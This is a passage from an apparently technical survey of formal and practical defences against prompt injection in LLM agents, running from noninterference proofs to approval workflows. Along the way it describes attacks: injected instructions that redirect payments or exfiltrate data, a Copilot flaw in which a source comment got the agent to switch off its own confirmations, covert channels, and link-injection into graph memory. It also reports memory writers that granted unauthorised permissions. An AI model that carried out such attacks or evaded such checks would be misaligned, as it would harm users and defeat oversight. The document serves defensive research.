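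The second theorem, **Reasoning Integrity**, compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂. They start with the same trusted entries and history, and they have the same typed inputs, random draws, schedule and length. Their untrusted content may differ in any way. Let DT be the complete record of what the system displayed to the user and what the user decided, and let Beh be the main model's operations, tool calls and replies. Then

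DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) implies Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂).

Equivalently, if an attacker changes the main model's behaviour, something in the display record must also differ. The attacker can still change a preview or persuade the user to accept a bad value. The theorem excludes any influence that bypasses the record, but it does not assume that the user decides correctly.

The proof uses the unwinding method. Its equivalence requires the two runs to have the same trusted entries, the same history for the main model and the same display record so far. The main model therefore chooses the same next operation in both runs. There are two cases:

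- If the operation displays nothing, the reply is a fixed message, an opaque reference or trusted text, and it is the same in both runs.
- If the operation displays something, the new parts of the two records must match, because the system only ever adds to the records and the complete records are equal. The user's decision and any released text are therefore the same as well.

Jiang and colleagues use an invoice example to show why tracking copied data is not enough. A user asks an agent to check a vendor's latest message and, if it concerns an overdue invoice, to fetch the vendor's payment history. The user types the vendor's name. A baseline monitor lets the agent read the message and requires confirmation only when an argument contains data copied from an untrusted source.

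| | The message says the invoice is overdue | The message says the vendor has already settled |
|---|---|---|
| Call to fetch the payment history | Yes | No |
| Argument | The vendor's name, as the user typed it | None |
| Confirmation request | None | None |

The baseline does not flag the call, because its only argument came from the user. But the message determined whether the call happened. Every argument meets Action Integrity, but Reasoning Integrity fails because both display records are empty and the behaviour differs. In PerMIT, the main model cannot read the message. The separate model would summarise it, and the user would have to confirm the summary before the main model could act on it, so the difference would appear in the record.

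Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified both theorems for PerMIT's single-user core. The theorems cover runs of any length and any strategy the main model might follow. Some extensions, such as confirming a batch of values within a longer run, still rely partly on written proofs. Lean checks a formal model of the system, so whoever deploys PerMIT has to make sure the software matches that formal model.

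On Trojan Hippo, no attacks succeeded when a language model made the confirmation decisions. When the main model checked its own requests, average task success was between 83% and 93% across four models, compared with 89% to 97% with an ideal user who always decided correctly. The checking model rejected 9% to 14% of harmless requests. Jiang and colleagues did not search for attack texts designed to fool the checking model, so these tests give little information about how well it would resist a determined attacker. Even with a gate that accepted everything, at most 10% of attacks succeeded, which suggests that hiding the text from the main model provided much of the protection.

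### LLMbda and random outputs

PerMIT's theorem compares runs that use the same random draws, while LLMbda's theorem is about probabilities. LLMbda, designed by Garby and colleagues, is a small programming language for agents in which every value and every conversation with a model carries a label. A model can write code while the agent is working, and that code runs under the same label rules.

Some runs never produce a result, because the program loops forever or a label check stops it, so the probabilities of the possible results may add up to less than 1. Garby and colleagues call two such distributions, μ and ν, compatible if some distribution ω, with a total of at most 1, gives every result at least as much probability as each of μ and ν does.

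The central theorem is that, for every program in the language and every observer, two starting points that look the same to the observer lead to compatible distributions of what the observer can see at the end. This property is called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. "Termination-insensitive" means that hidden data may affect whether a program finishes.

Suppose one wording of M3 leads to a payment in 60% of runs, another leads to a hold in 30%, and under both wordings the remaining runs never finish. These distributions are compatible because ω can give the payment 60% and the hold 30%, for a total of 90%. Now suppose every run finishes, with a payment in 60% of runs under one wording and 50% under the other, and a hold in the rest. ω would need at least 60% for the payment and 50% for the hold, which total 110%, so the theorem rules this case out.

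If a program always finishes, the distributions must be identical. Otherwise, they can differ by at most the average probability of not finishing. The theorem therefore guarantees little about an agent that label checks often stop.

The proof constructs ω from a modified version of the language. Whenever a computation's label moves out of the observer's view, the modified version skips the computation and returns an empty value. It has three properties:

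- It gives each visible result at least as much probability as the real program does.
- It behaves identically from both starting points, because it skips everything in which they differ.
- Its probabilities add up to at most 1.

It therefore supplies the single distribution that compatibility requires.

Lean has checked this proof. The interpreter that runs LLMbda programs and calls the model is also written in Lean, and another theorem shows that the interpreter's results follow the probabilities in the formal definition. That theorem assumes the model's responses follow a fixed probability distribution for each conversation, while the noninterference theorem assumes nothing about what the model writes. But Garby and colleagues treat data sources and tools as part of the program, and the developer must label the sources correctly and put label checks on sensitive tools.

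An LLMbda program can also raise a value's trust level with an explicit command, after which the integrity guarantee no longer covers that value's influence. A companion theorem shows that the secrecy guarantee still holds, no matter how often the program uses the command or what untrusted text an attacker supplies.

Garby and colleagues built an agent in LLMbda and tested it on the banking tasks in AgentDojo. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, it completed 75% of task runs. CaMeL completed 67% without its policy checks and 38% with them. Each system had only 48 runs, covering 16 tasks, so the margins of error are around 20 percentage points, and the LLMbda agent's lead over CaMeL without checks could be due to chance.

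Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on the LLMbda agent succeeded. In about two-thirds of the test cases, the attack needed a tool call that the agent's plan would never contain, so fixing the plan in advance was enough to stop it. The other 423 runs tested the labels more directly, and both successful attacks were among them. In each, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent's plan included a command that raised the trust level of those contents before the payment. Without that command, the label checks would have blocked the attack, but they would also have blocked a payment described in a genuine file.

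## What a noninterference proof leaves unprotected

A noninterference proof applies to a formal model of a system. It assumes that the labels are right and that the model includes everything an attacker can observe. It does not guarantee that the agents will get any work done, and it does not rule out trusted entries that mislead an agent.

### Mistakes in the trusted base

If an operator labels a source wrongly, the proof protects the wrong entries. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) asks operators to check, among other assumptions, that no attacker can write to a source the agent trusts. A work calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders violates this assumption, and so would the registry behind M1 if a thief could log in as the vendor.

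The monitor's own settings are also part of the trusted base. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) analyses CVE-2025-53773, a published flaw in the agent mode of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Copilot asked the user before running a terminal command but could edit project files without asking. One of those files held a setting that turned off all confirmations. A comment in a source file could therefore get the agent to change the setting and then run a command. A proof that treats the policy as fixed does not cover an agent that can rewrite the policy. The editor now asks the user before the agent changes files that hold such settings.

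Some systems have a separate policy for each tool. Girrens and Wang point out that the guarantees of these systems depend on every policy being correct and complete. A single flow rule for all tools is less expressive but leaves fewer places for a mistake.

### Signals outside the model

In 1973, Butler Lampson described covert channels, through which a program that is not allowed to send data can still reveal it by effects not intended as communication, such as the load it puts on a shared computer. The proofs for PerMIT and LLMbda compare the contents of outputs but not their timing. If a vendor's payment usually arrives within a minute but today takes a day, the vendor could guess that something had lowered the payments agent's label.

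Refusals can carry information too. *Causality Laundering* (2026) classifies them as a storage channel, because the agent's history records the refusal and a later, permitted action may reflect it. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, adds that an agent can convey information through the length of an output, the choice between acceptable phrasings, and the decision whether to make a call.

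Its designers accept that they cannot close these channels completely, so they narrow them by sending requests in fixed time windows, padding outputs to fixed sizes, restricting sensitive outputs to templates and limiting how often an agent may act. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) argues that any claim about a covert channel should state the channel's capacity as a number. For example, an agent that picks one of four fixed replies can convey at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits through the choice, or 20 bits in ten replies.

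Timing is harder to control. The same paper cites earlier work in which random delays and adaptive padding still leaked information, and only sending at a constant rate defeated a determined observer. A constant rate would be wasteful for most agents, but a company could easily pay all its suppliers at a fixed hour, which would hide any delay shorter than the time between payments.

### Loss of service

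A system can satisfy the two-run version of noninterference even if a stranger can stop automatic payments by sending an email, as long as the email's wording makes no difference. If an email arrives every day, the gate may hold payments every day. Dongol's criterion has the same gap. A monitor that refuses every call would pass it, so he recommends checking task completion separately.

Limits on the number of actions can backfire in a similar way. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply and the monitor then permits one outgoing message. An injected instruction uses that permission first to send out the private data, which blocks the user's reply. If the approval covers only the exact message the user approved, the injected call can't send anything else.

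Rules for removing bad entries need the same care. In PerMIT's shared tier, users build up trust in an entry by confirming it. Jiang and colleagues do not let a single rejection delete an entry, because an attacker could delete good entries that way. A rejection flags the entry and stops it from gaining further trust, and the next eligible users who need it act as a panel. Meanwhile, anyone can still use the entry after confirming it personally. PerMIT removes the entry only if enough of the panel reject it.

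Even if a separate agent handles inbound email, a task that depends on an email loses authority when an agent reads that email, and the sender decides when that happens.

### Which trusted entries a search finds

Untrusted writes can also change which trusted records an agent sees. Many memory systems store a graph that links each record to the people, companies and subjects it mentions. A search starts from the names in the query, spreads a score along the links and returns the highest-scoring records.

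Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found in *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* that one writer could change which of another writer's records were retrieved just by adding links. Suppose the payments store also contains a trusted but outdated entry with the vendor's previous account. A few new links could rank that entry above M1. Labels on individual entries, such as those in *AgentKernel*, cannot reveal this change, because every entry the agent reads is authentic. Whoever adds the links influences the agent through the choice of entries, which is an implicit flow.

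For a common scoring method called Personalized PageRank, new links to a record w bring it into the results, to a close approximation, when

s(w) + κ > m,

where s(w) is the record's score beforehand, κ is the score the links add and m is the score of the weakest record already in the results. In one test question, a wrong record was 0.00076 short, and five links added 0.00079, so it entered the top five. Since an operator can compute these numbers in advance, they show which queries are exposed before anyone attacks. In HippoRAG2, a graph memory that scores records this way, six links changed the results for 32% to 50% of queries, depending on the data.

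The obvious defence is to discard any result close to an untrusted link. It did worse than no defence, keeping the correct record in 17% of attacked queries against 50%, because the attacker's links ended next to the good records. Fei and colleagues instead propose an own-records rule. When a search runs for one party, another party's link counts only if it touches a record belonging to whoever added it. Let A be the writer's own records that the new links touch. On all records the writer does not own, the rule guarantees that

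total change in score ≤ c × (score of A before + score of A after).

Here c = 2/α, where α is the probability at each step that the scoring process returns to its starting points. HippoRAG2 sets α to 0.5, so c is 4. A writer whose records all score zero for a query therefore cannot change that query's results by adding links.

The own-records rule limits the other writer's influence but does not eliminate it, so it is weaker than noninterference. Blocking the other writer completely would be stronger, but on a memory of two-person conversations it reduced the share of relevant records found by 17.9 percentage points. The own-records rule caused no measurable loss there and a loss of up to 3.2 points on other data. In Graphiti, another graph memory, resubmitting a few of a user's own facts made 70% of 66 correct answers wrong when the system ranked facts by how often they appeared. With the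 rule, all but one stayed correct. The rule requires the store to record who added each link, which is one more reason to send index updates through the gate.

### Honest entries that mislead other users

An entry can have the right label and still do harm. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how one user's working conventions can affect another user's results. Both agents in the study ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. One wrote code to answer questions about two hospital databases and reused stored solutions to earlier questions. The other worked in a simulated Slack workspace where all users shared one conversation history.

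The researchers wrote 34 conventions that made sense for the user who stated them, such as "last year" meaning the past 12 months. They paired each convention with up to three related tasks from other users that the agent could complete correctly without the convention, and ran every pair three times. They then tried using a language model to filter out personal conventions before the system stored anything.

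| Shared state | Tasks contaminated, no filter | Tasks contaminated, with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital database MIMIC-III | 60% | 41% |
| Hospital database eICU | 71% | 33% |
| Slack workspace | 57% | 6% |

The filter worked on conversation, but in the hospital agent's memories it cleaned only the text, so the conventions remained in the stored code. Without the filter, 98% of the failures on eICU were wrong answers rather than missing ones, and a user would have had no warning. The researchers chose conventions that conflicted with the later tasks, so the rates measure how often an agent copies an unsuitable convention, not how often such conflicts arise in practice.

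Trust levels would not have helped, because legitimate users supplied the conventions. M2 could cause the same problem if the user meant the payment limit for one vendor and an agent applied it to every vendor. Yang and colleagues suggest recording the user, task and scope for each entry and checking them before anyone else reuses it, but they did not test this.

### Agents that misrecord their own permissions

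Memory can also give an agent permissions that nobody granted. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) measured how often this happens without an attacker. A "writer" model read an organisation's history, including permissions, changes and irrelevant remarks, and wrote a memory. An "executor" model then handled requests using only that memory. A hidden ledger determined which requests the organisation had authorised.

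In one case, a manager lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, then narrows the permission to lunches only. Later, a purchasing record lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The writer adds refreshments to the stored permission, and the executor places an unauthorised $6,000 order.

The study covered seven writers and two executors in procurement, cybersecurity and finance. When writers built a structured memory from the whole history at once, executors carried out 0.8% of unauthorised requests on average. When writers updated the memory piece by piece, as a long-running agent would, the average was 27.7%. Memory wrongly permitted up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests, depending on the domain. Executors carried out these wrongly permitted requests in 99.0% of trials, but carried out the same requests in only 1 of 390 trials after the researchers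 corrected the memory, so a more careful executor would have made little difference.

After the researchers fed descriptions of past actions from the agents' own logs back into memory, writers created 171 permission records that cited only those descriptions, compared with 4 in a control test.

A filter that kept only permissions citing authorised people cut unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate actions also fell, from 93.1% to 53.2%. Some of the records it kept cited the right person but misstated what that person had allowed. Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three updates cut unauthorised actions to 4.3% on average without reducing legitimate ones, though writers had to read up to three times as much text. The benefit could disappear quickly. In a small procurement test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when a rebuild followed the last misleading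 messages, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates came after the rebuild.

The cases were synthetic, so the rates may differ in real organisations, but the repair experiment is strong evidence that the fault was in the memory. The payments company's monitor is safest if it reads the limit from the user's original entry, M2, and never from an agent's restatement of it.

### Why strict noninterference is too strong

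Noninterference also rules out useful work. A calendar assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times violates the secrecy version of noninterference, because it is designed to disclose private data to anyone who asks. An agent that pays an invoice violates the integrity version, because it sends an amount that an outsider wrote.

Designers can write exceptions, but each task needs its own. Dongol also says that a policy on what an agent may release does not describe what an injected instruction adds. His alternative, published in November 2026, compares the real agent with a reference agent. Both run under the same monitor and follow the same plan, which a trusted planner fixes before either agent reads untrusted content. The reference agent's model reads the same kind of content but never obeys instructions in it.

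For a run r, let Sec(r) be the secrets, Act(r) the content the attacker supplies and Obs(r) what the attacker sees. Two runs leak the pair of secrets (σ₁, σ₂) if

Sec(r₁) = σ₁, Sec(r₂) = σ₂, Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂).

The real agent has relative security if the reference agent, starting from the same memory and trusted inputs, can also leak every pair that the real one leaks. The attacker may send the reference agent different content. The calendar assistant passes even if it obeys an email that says "send your calendar", because a genuine meeting request would have made the reference agent reveal the same information. If an injection also extracts a password reset code, the assistant fails, because no email makes the reference agent send one.

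The definition limits which secrets an attacker can tell apart, not how much the attacker learns at once. Suppose the reference agent lets a stranger guess a secret and answers yes or no. An injection that reveals the whole secret still satisfies the definition, because for any two secrets, some guess would tell them apart. Dongol gives a stricter, uniform version that rejects this case by fixing the reference agent's input independently of the secrets.

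### Relative integrity and robustness

Dongol's companion paper applies the comparison to actions. An agent has relative integrity if, whenever two runs with the same trusted inputs behave differently, the reference agent can reproduce each run's sequence of trusted inputs and effects. If the user asks an agent to pay an invoice, obeying an injected order to make a second payment violates relative integrity, because the reference agent pays only once. Obeying an injected order to change the payee does not violate it, because the reference agent would also pay that payee if given a fraudulent invoice naming them.

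By the same reasoning, a plan that takes the account number from M3 can pay a fraudster and still satisfy relative integrity, because the comparison excludes faults that both agents share. A company would still need the label rules, which would hold this payment.

An agent can pass both tests and remain unsafe. Suppose a support desk uses a model to check customers' credentials, and the model accepts an email that merely states that the check is complete. A customer with the right credential could have received both the order details the desk reveals and the reply it sends. But the same email now works for every customer, which no email could do with the reference agent. The agent therefore violates relative robustness, which requires the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the actions. Comparing credentials in ordinary code fixes the problem.

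### Verdicts on common defences

Dongol judged small models of common defences by all three criteria.

| Defence | Security | Integrity | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking tools at the first untrusted read | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Revoking them only after that read | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Allowing only listed arguments | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text and asks the model not to obey it | Fails | Fails | Fails |
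| A quarantined model without labels | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| A quarantined model with CaMeL-style labels | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| User approval of a tool | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| User approval of an exact call | Holds | Holds | Holds |

These verdicts assume worst-case model behavior. Spotlighting fails because a model might ignore the marks, even if real models rarely do. Approval of exact calls holds only if the model does not obey injections forever and the attacker cannot see timing. The CaMeL-style design passes partly because it blocks even the honest reply. It fails if the plan branches on the quarantined model's answer, because the labels track data but not which branch was chosen. Dongol did not model CaMeL's stricter mode, which is meant to close this gap.

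A general theorem supports the first row, which resembles FIDES's rule for trusted actions. Relative security holds for every plan if, at the first untrusted read, the monitor permanently revokes every tool an injection could call. The theorem assumes that each injection makes a single call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. In a banking task from AgentDojo, this defence stopped the fraudulent transfer but also blocked the payment the user had asked for. A list of approved payees let the requested payment through, but would not stop an injection from paying a listed company twice.

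Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean, has checked the definitions, the general theorems and the verdicts on 25 example agents. The formalization for the first paper alone is about 31,600 lines. The proofs do not cover agents that choose every step as they go, groups of agents, or tools whose replies depend on the request. They also assume that a fresh session keeps nothing from earlier untrusted content, which is false when an agent retrieves old memories. A monitor could treat each retrieval of an untrusted entry as a new untrusted read, but a store shared by three agents would still need its own proof.

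### Bounding the chance of a violation

Dongol's criteria give a yes-or-no answer, but some monitors have to rely on components that are right only most of the time, such as tools that detect or redact personal data. For such monitors, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper limit on the probability that an action breaks the policy in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*.

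In their example, an agent redacts file A, combines it with file B and sends the result to an outside company. A is sensitive with probability 0.9, B with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The result is sensitive if B is, or if A is and the redaction fails. If these events are independent, the risk is

0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272.

But the tool may fail on the kind of data that A contains. The chance that two events both happen can be as high as the smaller of their probabilities, here 0.1. The chance that at least one happens can be as high as their sum, here 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks actions at a risk of 30% would stop this action if it used the worst case, but would let it through if it assumed independence.

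An exact calculation needs a variable for every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new fact. The researchers solve a smaller problem that tracks only single facts and pairs, and prove that its answer is never below the true worst case. On recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, their method blocked every action whose worst-case risk exceeded the limit, and at least 98% of the actions it blocked were over the limit. With a limit of 20%, a method that assumed independence caught only 60% of the actions over the limit on one of the benchmarks. The new method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. The researchers generated the error rates at random and left out complicated runs, so these results test the calculation rather than the safety of a deployed agent.

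On long runs with many combined inputs, the limit can rise towards 100%, and the monitor would then block everything. The method also assumes that tools fail independently of what an attacker does. That assumption may be reasonable when the payments company redacts its own files for a vendor, but not when it judges an email such as M3, whose author can choose wording that a detector is likely to miss.

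## Letting work continue after the agent has read untrusted material

After reading M4 at step 190, the payments agent needs approval for every payment, even a routine one to the registry's account. The company still owes the vendor money, so it needs a way to make an exception that the email's author can't exploit. It has four main options.

| Option | What it changes | When it fits | How it fails |
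|---|---|---|---|
| Approve one exact action | This action may run once | A person can check a few important actions | The person approves without checking |
| Endorse a value | The value becomes trusted for later use | Many later actions need the same value | The value is false, or the endorsement covers text nobody checked |
| Transform the data | A trusted program produces a safer version, such as a redacted file | A fixed rule can remove the risk | The program misses something |
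| Read in a separate branch | Only the branch becomes tainted | The task needs a short answer from untrusted text | The answer has the right form but is false |

If the agent has already read the email, the only option that helps is approving a single action. The others keep the agent's context clean only if the company uses them before the email's text enters it.

### Approving one exact action

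In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that uses such approvals, which they call rulings. Like a user's approval in Louck's monitor, a ruling covers one exact call and works only once. The monitor obtains the ruling and sends the call in one indivisible step. The agent's label stays the same, so its next payment needs another ruling.

A person, a fixed rule or another model can issue rulings. Each has a mandate, registered in advance, that limits what it may approve. A mandate might let a clerk approve messages only to existing vendors, so an attacker who fooled the clerk still couldn't get a message sent to anyone else.

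*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies the same idea to sending out sensitive data. It ties each approval to the recipient, the content, the versions of the source entries and a deadline. If a crash leaves it unclear whether the data went out, the system treats the approval as used and does not try again. The same rule would prevent a double payment, though somebody would have to find out whether the first payment went through.

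The approver also needs to see the right facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction gets the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. An approver who sees only the tool, recipient and file name would find nothing wrong.

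The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and showed each person one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
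| The same facts, with the relevant earlier events linked to the request | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Linking the facts may also have helped, but the uncertainty range for that difference included zero. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two fullest prompts.

### Approval fatigue

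Kim and colleagues' concern about inattentive approvals has experimental support. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

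The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. A company could give such a classifier limited authority to approve actions, but not use it in place of the label rules.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people asked to approve or reject actions as they came up allowed 40.3% of the overreaching actions they saw. Rules that users wrote in advance did worse, blocking 25 percentage points less overreach than these approvals among the first 94 participants.

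Some users stop reviewing the agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that 80 involved automatically approved actions, often because users had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. A monitor should therefore not treat a long run of approvals as standing permission.

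Asking users to review plans may be a partial remedy. In Anthropic's figures, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans give people more to disagree with, but they may also get more attention because there are fewer of them.

### Endorsing a value and planning for fewer approvals

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, an agent designed to reduce the number of requests. It builds on FIDES, which hides untrusted values from the main model. Prudentia shows the model its own label and each tool's policy, and requires it to explain why it needs a hidden value before revealing it.

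When the agent reveals the value, it can ask the user to endorse it. If the user agrees, the value becomes trusted and the agent's context keeps its label. For example, if a harmless email contains ten tasks that each need a protected tool, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. If the agent won't need a protected tool after reading the email, it can skip the request and let its context become tainted.

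Endorsing the whole email has a serious drawback, because if it contained an eleventh task that the user overlooked, the agent could carry that out too. Prudentia has no equivalent option for declassification, because whether private data should be sent out depends heavily on the situation. Kolluri and colleagues prefer to have the user judge each such call.

To measure how much an agent depends on people, they count the calls in a run that the policy would not allow without approval. For n tasks, let v(τᵢ) be that count for run τᵢ. The completion rate with at most k approvals per task is

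TCR@k = (number of completed tasks with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n.

On AgentDojo with o3-mini and no approvals, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks, FIDES completed 50.1%, and an agent with labels but no hidden values completed 35.5%. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 approvals across the whole benchmark, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. It completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

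No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would approve harmless requests and stop harmful ones, but Anthropic's experiment makes the second assumption doubtful. Fewer requests may still help, since users are more likely to give each one proper attention.

Endorsements can also be narrower. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), a model may propose a value such as a file path or a time interval, but trusted code checks it against trusted records and releases it for only one destination field. The code rejects even a correctly formatted value if the policy doesn't allow it. A user could likewise endorse an account number for one vendor's record without endorsing the rest of the email.

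### Rules that keep exceptions safe

An attacker may try to influence an exception as well as the agent's ordinary actions. Robust declassification, which Zdancewic and Myers introduced in 2001, prevents untrusted data from causing or changing a release of secret information. In *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, Kanniwadi and Myers (2026) explain it by comparing an active attacker, who can change untrusted data, with a passive one, who can only watch. A system satisfies robust declassification if the active attacker learns no more than the passive one.

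Their example of a violation is

p := u × s,

where p is public, s is secret and u is untrusted. If u starts at zero, a passive attacker sees only zero. An active attacker can set u to 1 and read the secret. In the payments store, the same thing would happen if the user let an agent send the vendor "whatever document the email asks for" and the email asked for the payment limit.

Endorsement needs a similar restriction. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) describes a sealed-bid auction in which Alice and Bob send their bids to an auctioneer, who endorses both and then reveals them. Bob can't read Alice's bid, but in a badly labelled system he can submit "Alice's bid plus 1" without knowing the number, and win by the smallest possible margin. The auctioneer's mistake is to endorse a bid that contains information Bob wasn't allowed to read.

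Their remedy, transparent endorsement, allows a system to endorse a value only if the person who supplied it could read it. In this report's labels, a value with reader set R from supplier u qualifies only if

u ∈ R.

Nonmalleable information flow combines this rule with robust declassification, so that a system can relax both secrecy and integrity under control.

Suppose the sender of M3 asks the company to "settle the balance up to your limit", and M5 is a proposal to pay exactly the limit given in M2. The sender has never seen the limit but has caused it to be used as the payment amount. Only staff may read M5, so the rule prevents the gate from endorsing that amount. The sender may read M3, so the rule allows the user to endorse an account number taken directly from the email, although it doesn't establish that the number is correct.

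Cecchetti and colleagues define their properties by comparing four runs. Kanniwadi and Myers argue that these definitions are hard to understand, partly because they depend on where the program's endorsement and declassification commands appear. Their version considers only what the system does. For every attacker A, there must be a weaker attacker A′ such that

behaviour(system, A) = behaviour(system, A′).

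A′ can only watch under robust declassification, but under nonmalleable information flow it can change untrusted data, as long as the changes don't depend on secrets it can't see.

They also prove that, in programs their type checker accepts, an attacker can achieve nothing more than it could by interacting with the program at its endorsements and declassifications. A security review can therefore concentrate on those exceptions. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the proofs. They cover a small programming language, so an agent's monitor would need to enforce equivalent rules for the result to apply.

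LLMbda, the agent language by Garby and colleagues, has a related safeguard, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) demonstrates with a short program. If untrusted data determines whether a program reaches an endorsement command, the resulting value stays untrusted. The contents of an email therefore can't raise its trust level by causing the program to endorse it.

### How APPA checks a call

APPA uses labels with a reader set and a trust level, and it checks each call twice. Before the call, the monitor works out what the agent's label would be afterwards. If L is the current label and d is the label that the tool's contract declares for its result, the new label would be

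c = L ⊕ d.

The monitor applies the policy to c, which matters for tools that read and send data in one step. In an example from Kravchenko and colleagues, a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. A check on L would allow the call because the agent has not read anything confidential yet. But only insiders may read the ledger, so c excludes the outsider, and the monitor blocks the call before the tool reads anything.

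The monitor runs the second check after the call, before adding the result to the model's context, because the result may not match the contract. This check can't undo an email or a payment, but it can keep unexpected data away from the agent.

Before making a call that would make the label more restrictive, the agent must explicitly accept the change, which gives it a chance to choose another route while it still has its authority. APPA lets through results from tools that have no label and treats them as "unknown". When an action depends on the missing label, a registered function must supply one, within a limit set in advance, or the action fails.

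Each new result can only make APPA's label more restrictive, as under Biba's low-water mark, so reading M1 again after M3 does not make the agent trusted. With |U| possible readers and |T| trust levels, the label can change at most |U| + |T| − 1 times before it is as restrictive as possible.

### What can clear a block

Since more reading can't restore trust or readers, APPA's designers list the other changes that can clear a block:

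- The agent completes a required earlier step, such as logging a legal clearance before sending contract terms.
- An approver issues a ruling for the exact call.
- A registered program produces a safer version of the data or assigns a missing label.
- The agent makes the restrictive call in a child branch, leaving its own label unchanged.

The monitor searches combinations of these registered steps and reports to the agent which ones would work. If a working combination exists, the search finds it. The search does not cover changes outside the monitor's model, such as a company giving somebody new access to a document.

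Each change removes only certain blocks. Logging a clearance satisfies a rule about the order of steps but does not raise trust. If a policy allows only one release and the agent has already made it, no further step can satisfy the rule, so the agent can make another release only if an authorized approver waives the rule.

None of these changes raises the agent's own label, and cleaning its session is a separate task. A redacted copy or a branch helps if the agent has not yet read the original. Once the payments agent has M4 in its context, only a ruling lets it make a payment that requires a trusted context.

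### Child branches and answers of a fixed shape

A child branch starts with a copy of the parent's conversation and the parent's label. Without the label, an agent could read a secret, open a branch and send the secret from there. Unused approvals do not pass between parent and child.

When the child reads the untrusted text, only the child's label changes. If the parent discards the child without taking a result, the parent's label doesn't change. Discarding the child doesn't undo its outside actions, so the monitor records them in a log that all branches share.

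If the parent needs an answer from the child, it can set the answer's format before the child reads anything. APPA allows yes-or-no values, numbers within set limits, choices from a fixed list, and short lists or records built from these, but not free text.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar restriction to a shopping agent. A quarantined model reads each product review and returns two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The shopping agent uses the median scores. A review can't pass instructions to the agent through these numbers, but a seller who posts enough fake reviews can still raise the median. Jacob and colleagues explicitly exclude misleading information from the attacks they try to stop.

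As with the yes-or-no questions in FIDES, checking an answer's format can't show whether the answer is true. A fraudster's account number has the same format as the vendor's. In APPA, the answer stays untrusted unless the operator has decided in advance to trust it. The answer also keeps its secrecy restrictions, since even a choice from a short list can reveal something about private data.

Fixed formats can also leave out something the task needs. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) instead let an agent that reads untrusted text pass short written hints to an agent that can act. They limit the length because, in their experience, successful attacks on the strongest models tend to need long texts. This limit relies on how current models behave rather than on a guarantee, and it offers little protection against a false bank account number, which fits in a very short hint.

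### How well APPA works

Kravchenko and colleagues ran 6,600 test episodes with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The episodes covered 24 tasks from AgentThreatBench, an existing set of security tests, and 20 office workflows from Bench-Corp, their own benchmark. Half the episodes used a "chaos" prompt that encouraged the model to follow instructions in the material it read.

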